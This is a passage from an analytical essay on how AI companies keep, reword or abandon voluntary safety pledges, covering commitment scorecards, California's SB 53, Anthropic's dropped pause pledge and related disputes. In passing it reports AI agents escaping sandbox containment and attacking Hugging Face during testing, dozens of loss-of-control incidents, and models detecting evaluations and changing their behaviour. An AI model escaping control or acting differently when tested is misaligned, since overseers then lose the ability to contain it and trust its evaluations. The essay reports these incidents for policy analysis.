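| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Whether the auditor and committee exist, but not what they find unless someone publishes it |

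The easiest pledge to check is a promise to publish a document. The Seoul signatories said they would publish their frameworks by a summit in France in February 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so by its count at least four of the original sixteen signatories were ten months late.

The more important Seoul promise is harder to check. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, describing a commitment to "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The company decides what is sufficient and holds most of the evidence. Even with full access, outsiders might not be able to verify that a company kept the promise, because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

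The 2026 accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its auditors and the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit that month could make breaches easier to notice, but only if they can report their findings outside the company.

### What a score of 53% means

The White House set up no system to monitor the 2023 commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

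The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. For each question, they searched what the company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

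Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, using the same rubric and documents. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement about whether a company had kept its word came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. Von Stein raised the same problem about the IMF treaty, where signatories'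 good records may reflect only which countries chose to sign, not an effect of signing.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and audio so that people can tell where they came from. The average was 92%, partly because companies that make no such content got the points automatically. The eight companies that make it averaged 84%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got all three points. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies could have earned at most two points each, or 10 of the 48 points available (21%).

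A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score the same zero as a company with none if it never described its security. Some of this silence is reasonable, since a detailed description could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so a company can evidently say something useful about its security without revealing much.

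The scoring was also generous in places. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for constructive steps even when it also did something that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to advertise anyway.

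The 53% therefore measures how much an outsider could confirm from the companies' own documents, not the share of promises they kept or whether the commitments changed what they did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them, and suggest that companies report their progress six months after signing.

A later scorecard looked at whether companies had changed their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, regularly grades nine leading companies. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute's most recent index as of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. Checking companies only against their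 current policies would not reveal this, because a company can weaken a promise and then fully keep the weaker version.

### When is a model released?

A dispute about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that whether a company has kept a pledge can depend on one undefined word. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and developers and within days to anyone with an account. It did not publish a model card at the time, the document in which developers normally describe a model's tests and limitations. When journalists asked why, Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, which critics complained contained little about dangerous capabilities, and a fuller version later that month.

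In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It also said its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

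The critics' best argument is that the label "experimental" made no difference to the risk. Many people were using one of the most capable models in the world, and a report on its dangers is most useful before they start using it. Google's best argument is that neither text set a deadline. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. They also promised to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information, but they didn't promise a report on the day of each release.

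On the Seoul text, I think — no reader could establish a breach from the dates alone.

The critics have a stronger case under the White House commitments, in which Google had promised reports on all significant new public releases, although those commitments also set no deadline. Nearly everyone who follows AI knew what Google had done and when, so n was close to 1 in that group. People argued only about b, whether Google's conduct counted as a breach.

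### From a published policy to a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, large AI companies write their own safety frameworks and are legally required to follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions while giving the state power to check their claims.

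The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out what they must do:

- Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year.
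- Publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.

The statute also requires these companies to comply with their frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That should make it harder for a company to drop a commitment quietly, as happened with many emissions targets.

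SB 53 would have narrowed the argument about Gemini without ending it. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others, but excludes cases where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still argue that an experimental release fell under the exclusion, though that would be hard to argue if the company was selling access to the public.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company covered by the strictest rules, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. One such fine would not deter a company that expects to earn hundreds of millions from an early release. The law may do more by forcing companies to publish information and by letting a court decide whether there was a breach. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue if their employer retaliates,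 which helps because they may be the only people who know about a breach.

Companies can still keep serious failures secret. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The law's reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Companies report to the state's emergency office rather than to the public. OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend the law by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

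New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law that adds an audit requirement. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

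Audits would address the scorecards' main weakness, their reliance on what companies choose to publish. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that an earlier bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, included third-party audits. The governor vetoed that bill, and SB 53 left audits out, but Wiener predicted that they could return under the next governor.

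### The first alleged breach of SB 53

Critics were already comparing companies' releases with their safety policies before SB 53 took effect. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and then violated it by releasing the model Grok Code Fast 1. SB 53 did not yet require xAI to follow the policy.

OpenAI did have such a duty when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that this level required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It also alleged that OpenAI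 had released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

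The critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led international tests of how well models complete tasks on their own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

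OpenAI's reading may be what the framework's drafters meant. It makes some sense for a rule aimed at models that could escape human control to depend on autonomy as well as hacking skill. But outsiders first saw the clarification in the report on the model whose release depended on it, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI was explaining its original intention or adjusting the rule to fit the release.

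The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since then. This doesn't show that OpenAI complied, because officials may have investigated and found nothing, decided the wording was too unclear to win a case, or never looked into it.

### Misleading customers and investors

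A company that breaks a pledge can also face a case under older laws against deception, which apply mainly to statements of fact. A company that sincerely promises to test its next model and later changes its mind may not have deceived anyone, but it has made a false statement if it says it tested the model when it didn't. Breaking a pledge therefore becomes riskier once the company starts assuring people that it is keeping it.

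On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on this basis, among others. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, but not SB 53.

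OpenAI has denied being careless about the problem. A spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

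The complaint about being singled out deserves some weight. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and that other companies' silence did not mean they had avoided such failures. If the state sues mainly the companies that admit to problems, others will learn to admit less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 of them publicly. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, but OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the allegation is right, even an official with subpoena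 power can struggle to learn what happened.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and an order to change the company's practices. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. A defendant would owe at most $25,000 for ten misleading statements counted once each, but up to $2.5 billion if the court counted a violation for each of a million misled customers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either amount.

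Investors have similar protection under federal securities law, which forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including those of private companies. In March 2024, the SEC fined two small investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI and what their products could do. An investor suing over a safety pledge would also have to show that the pledge mattered to the decision to buy, which may be difficult if breaking it made the company more money.

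### Will enforceable pledges become vaguer?

Once a court can enforce a pledge, the company's lawyers have a reason to word it vaguely, so that a breach is harder to prove. A company that pledges "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has completed these five tests" risks a penalty if it releases one after only four. It could defend itself much more easily if it had pledged to "conduct appropriate testing before release."

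In the earlier invented example, n is 0.9, b is 0.5, w is 0.8 and L is 10, so the expected cost of retreat is 3.6, compared with a gain of 2. If a new law raises L to 15, the expected cost rises to 5.4. But if the company responds by rewriting its pledge so that b falls to 0.2, the expected cost drops to about 2.2. That is lower than before the law and only just exceeds the gain from retreating.

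Deception law creates a similar incentive. American courts often dismiss investors' lawsuits over vague assurances because no reasonable investor would have relied on them. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a health insurer had advertised its commitment to following the rules and then got into trouble with regulators for breaking them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim against it because its statements were too generic to be misleading. A company that wanted to sound responsible at little legal risk would keep its statements similarly generic.

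There isn't yet good evidence that SB 53 has had this effect. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone can't show whether legal risk influenced the decision. In the emissions study by Jiang and colleagues, more targets disappeared in countries with mandatory disclosure, but that is only a weak hint. Companies also had reasons to prefer flexible wording before any law applied. OpenAI published its clause about competitors in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53.

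Legislators can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 already requires companies to describe how they assess risk thresholds and apply safeguards, so a general statement of good intentions would not be enough. But Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. If the state requires too little detail, companies can comply by making promises that nobody could show they had broken. Requiring a great deal may lock companies into tests that become outdated within months, and they will keep amending their frameworks. The 30-day rule would at least leave a public record of each change and the company's reason for it.

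## AI companies that dropped safety pledges, and who objected

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, with stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no pause pledge.

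Few retreats from an AI red line are as well documented as Anthropic's. The company announced the change publicly and explained it at length, and nine months later it sold shares to the public. Several audiences therefore had the information and the opportunity to punish the company.

### What Anthropic gave up

The pledge had always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it used this exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including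 the risk from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. The board could also amend the policy.

Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new policy has four main parts:

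- Commitments that hold whatever rivals do, mainly to keep the existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons.
- Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone, as it wrote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the April update. They include security good enough to stop hostile governments from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously required of itself.
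- A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. Anthropic promises to report its progress but says that these are not hard commitments.
- Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the company decided to go ahead with them.

Anthropic withdrew a promise about what it would do later but did not lower any safeguard already in force. A customer who used its models on 25 February got the same product with the same protections as the day before.

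### Why the company said it changed course

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). Anthropic conceded in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

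Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, put less weight on competition. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year, and that its main purpose was to correct design flaws. Hard commitments are useful if their drafters predict the future correctly, but otherwise a company may have to spend its effort on the wrong precautions.

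Karnofsky's most specific complaint is about how the pledge affected Anthropic's own judgment. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach the next danger thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years. Anyone deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore knew that a "yes" could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt strong pressure to conclude that the models had not yet reached the thresholds.

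The binding condition doesn't account for a company deciding that its pledge doesn't yet apply. A company has more reason to decide this when the penalty for openly breaking the pledge is larger, especially if it runs the tests that determine whether the pledge applies.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a developer that stopped would seem to be raising a false alarm and some rivals would see an opportunity.

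He does credit the old policy with one success, which was getting many departments to cooperate on making Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. He thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the company had announced a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it, and little from the threat of a pause. He expects the Roadmap's more achievable goals to work the same way, much as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record, though he admits this is an open question. If he is right about the embarrassment, a modest pledge can influence a company even when the company would abandon a drastic one the first time it was tested.

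### The case against

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published the fullest criticism on 1 April, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He agrees that a company that isn't going to keep a promise should admit it early, but objects that people had relied on this promise and that Anthropic had benefited from their reliance.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. In one online argument, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the critic plainly hadn't read it, and quoted the pause pledge. Hubinger has since said he was explaining what the limits were and never claimed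 they couldn't change.

The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this, saying the policy was meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. But he accepted that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He said this showed poor judgment and deserved criticism, including of himself.

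The escape clause is a weaker defence than it first appears, because version 3.0 would have surprised even someone who read the footnote carefully in 2024. The 2024 wording required that a rival reach the danger threshold first, or be about to, and that the extra risk from Anthropic be small. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach the threshold first.

Habryka's position comes closest to a pure audience cost. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Disapproval of the new policy therefore can't explain his anger.

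Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is either bad or fine. Mowshowitz answers that anger at broken commitments was supposed to enforce them. An audience that judged only the merits would impose no audience cost, so pledges would inform people about a company's plans without binding it. Karnofsky accepts this because he thinks nobody can yet write good long-term rules for AI. His critics object because they expect companies to find a justification for any change that suits them.

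In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but without the full ASL-4 definition. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the page listing the policy's versions didn't mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy linked from it did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that it had a rigorous process for making changes. It later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. The original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those capabilities.

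### Press, customers and investors

In 2026, unlike in 2025, anyone who followed AI would have noticed the retreat. *Time* reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy, Semafor also described it as a dropped pledge, and CNN's headline used the word "ditching" for the company's core promise. Kaplan denied making a U-turn, but most reporters called it a retreat, so both n and b were high. Not all coverage of the company was hostile, as Duffy and Eadicicco also described researchers applauding Anthropic for resisting Pentagon demands that same week.

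Customers showed no sign of minding. Anthropic reported an annual revenue run rate, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, of $14 billion on 12 February and more than $30 billion on 6 April. It retreated from its safety pledge between those dates.

These figures rule out a mass departure, but some customers may still have left. To measure the penalty, we would need to know what Anthropic would have earned if it had kept the pledge. If the retreat cost it 3% of its revenue, the April figure would otherwise have been about $31 billion. That loss would be over $900 million a year, but nobody outside the company could have detected it. Companies with annual contracts also couldn't easily leave within six weeks. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon may also have attracted customers who made up for any it lost.

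There is little reason to expect a large hidden loss, though, because the pledge mainly protected the public, and companies tend to lose little when they wrong people who aren't their customers or investors.

Investors' reaction is harder to judge, because Anthropic was still a private company in February and had no daily share price. By the time its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, anyone who cared about the pledge had known for nine months that the company had dropped it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors plainly didn't shun the company, but they might have paid more, or less, if it had kept its pause pledge.

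Anthropic's shares have since moved sharply, and nobody has separated the causes. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Two days later it said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose about 7% at the opening (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders had been relieved when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

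### Staff and governments

Employees could have hurt Anthropic most, since it competes for a small number of researchers and had recruited many of them by promising to be careful. Those who spoke publicly mostly defended the change. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be and was looking for commitments that would achieve more. Thomas described something like grief for the spirit of the first version but thought the new one was better. Mowshowitz collected staff reactions five weeks later and recorded no resignations over the change.

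Anthropic may have softened the reaction by telling staff about the change in advance. Thomas said that staff had been able to read early discussion of something like version 3.0 since January 2025, more than a year before it took effect, and that drafts had circulated widely for at least three months. Employees who objected had time to argue, change their minds or leave quietly, while outsiders learned of the change on the day it took effect.

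Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI largely because they thought it took safety too lightly, but unhappy Anthropic employees also had few better places to go. According to the Future of Life Institute, the other leading developers had weakened or abandoned similar promises, so a firm pause pledge was not easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic had also grown to more than 5,000 people, many of whom had joined a successful technology company rather than a small group of safety researchers. Habryka pointed out that senior employees now owned shares worth tens of millions of dollars or more, which gave them a reason not to harm the company.

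The best-known departure came in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He objected to how fast both companies were developing dangerous technology. OpenAI had never made Anthropic's pause pledge, so his objection can't have been only to a broken promise.

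No public record shows a government penalising Anthropic for dropping the pledge. California may never have been able to enforce it under SB 53, because Anthropic had written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to loosen other restrictions, so the most powerful government audience did not want a stricter company.

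### The safety community from February to November

AI risk researchers were the audience most likely to notice the retreat, and they disagreed about it. Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but viewed it more positively after studying it. They still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they welcomed the Risk Reports, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. People who had already dismissed the pledge as empty had no trust in it to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

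People who had believed Anthropic's pledge discounted what the company said next. When Thomas described the company as "committed" to its new reports, Habryka objected to the word, and Mowshowitz suggested "intending" instead. Mowshowitz also promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and doing so significantly hurt the company. This loss of credibility is the clearest documented penalty for the retreat. Anthropic now has to do more to be believed, although the loss doesn't show up in its revenue.

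Relations worsened through the autumn. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed.

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using its safety reputation to win over investors and employees, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". At least 80 people had signed when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and CAIS later counted more than 1,000. The signatories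 included Nobel laureates and safety researchers, but also accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and so are unlikely to have signed over the loss of a promise to pause.

"Quietly" fairly describes some of the 2025 edits, but not the February 2026 change, which Anthropic announced on its blog and discussed with *Time*. CAIS made clear that it meant the February change as well. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that CAIS's announcement accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, dropping its commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety legislation.

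On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI systems to build more capable successors without meaningful human oversight. Coxon, one of the protesters, said that investors' decisions didn't matter because "we have to stop RSI", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Members of a second group, Stop AI, then sat down in front of the entrance, and police arrested four of them, KTVU reported in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

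The protesters would have objected to Anthropic's research even if the company had never made the pledge, because they were not asking it to restore the 2023 policy. The timing also suggests that they objected more to the research than to the broken promise. People who were angry mainly about the promise had most reason to demonstrate in February or March, but the crowds came in November. By then AI was doing much more of Anthropic's own research, and METR had found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

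The CAIS statement is harder to classify. Other companies are pursuing self-improving AI too, and CAIS singled out Anthropic partly because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Anthropic was thus treated more harshly than its rivals for similar conduct because of what it had said about itself, which looks like an audience cost. But CAIS had other reasons to choose Anthropic. It believes the company has advanced self-improvement more aggressively than anyone else, and the share sale guaranteed publicity. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while weakening its earlier commitments. In that argument, the retreat is evidence of what sort of company Anthropic is, much as voters in Smith's model take backing down as evidence of incompetence.

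One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that the community punished Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than it punished OpenAI for laughing at the idea of safety. A company watching this might conclude that it is better never to make a pledge.

The safety community may also be a weaker audience than its size suggests. The Center for AI Safety claims in its newsletter *AISN #86* that Anthropic's leaders built most of the field and are roughly its only funders, and that researchers hold back for fear of losing grants and jobs. The funding claim comes from a critic and is probably too strong, since other philanthropists have funded this work for years. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so the researchers best able to judge a retreat from a pledge may increasingly depend on money from the company that made it.

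Anthropic answers that it is still trying to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others will compete on safety. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". This is close to a new pause pledge, but unlike the 2023 version it includes no thresholds or tests, so it would be hard to show that he had broken it.

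### Computing power, weapons and a clause about rivals

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything near 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

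The wording had left OpenAI room to argue, because it was unclear whether the team would get an equal share of the computing resources each year or most of them at the end. When five US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the commitment, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that at least 20% of its computing resources would go to safety efforts "across the entire company". This was a looser promise, though it sounds the same, because a company can count far more work as safety than one team's research.

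The visible penalty came from OpenAI's staff. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic. Employees could see the shortfall, and those who minded could move to a rival that promised to be more careful. Leike also had broader disagreements with OpenAI's leaders, so the broken promise alone may not have made him leave.

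In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". On 4 February 2025 it removed the list of forbidden uses. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

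Human rights groups condemned the change, and some employees mocked it on internal message boards. That April, the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join a union, partly because of the dropped pledge. Google's employees had reacted more strongly in 2018 to a military contract, before they won the pledge, than they did to its removal. They may have changed their minds about military work after Russia invaded Ukraine. They may also have been more afraid to object, because Google had dismissed dozens of people in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

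Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 7% of its market value the day after Google dropped its pledge. The fall is almost no evidence of how investors reacted to that decision, because Alphabet had published disappointing cloud revenue and a very large spending plan the same afternoon. An event study can't separate the effects of announcements that reach investors together.

The third case is the clause about competitors that OpenAI added in April 2025. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could deploy only models whose remaining risk was "medium" or lower, whatever anyone else released. The clause made that limit depend partly on what rivals released, which OpenAI justified by saying the risk landscape might change. Critics called it a race to the bottom, but the argument soon faded. Adler, who had left OpenAI the previous year, focused on another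 change, complaining that the company had stopped requiring tests of some fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of revisions.

The clause gave OpenAI much the same freedom that Anthropic had given itself in its 2024 footnote, and neither exception provoked much lasting anger. OpenAI kept its main rule when it added the clause, but Anthropic later removed its own, and its critics were still citing that change nine months afterward.

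## AI companies that paid to hold a line or to slow down

In the week that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it kept two other limits, refusing to let the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by trying to shut Anthropic out of a whole market, whereas the company lost no visible business over the pledge it dropped.

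### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and it held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of the models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to agree. Anthropic had a fair idea of the possible consequences of refusing. Duffy and Eadicicco reported before the deadline that Hegseth planned to respond to a refusal by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

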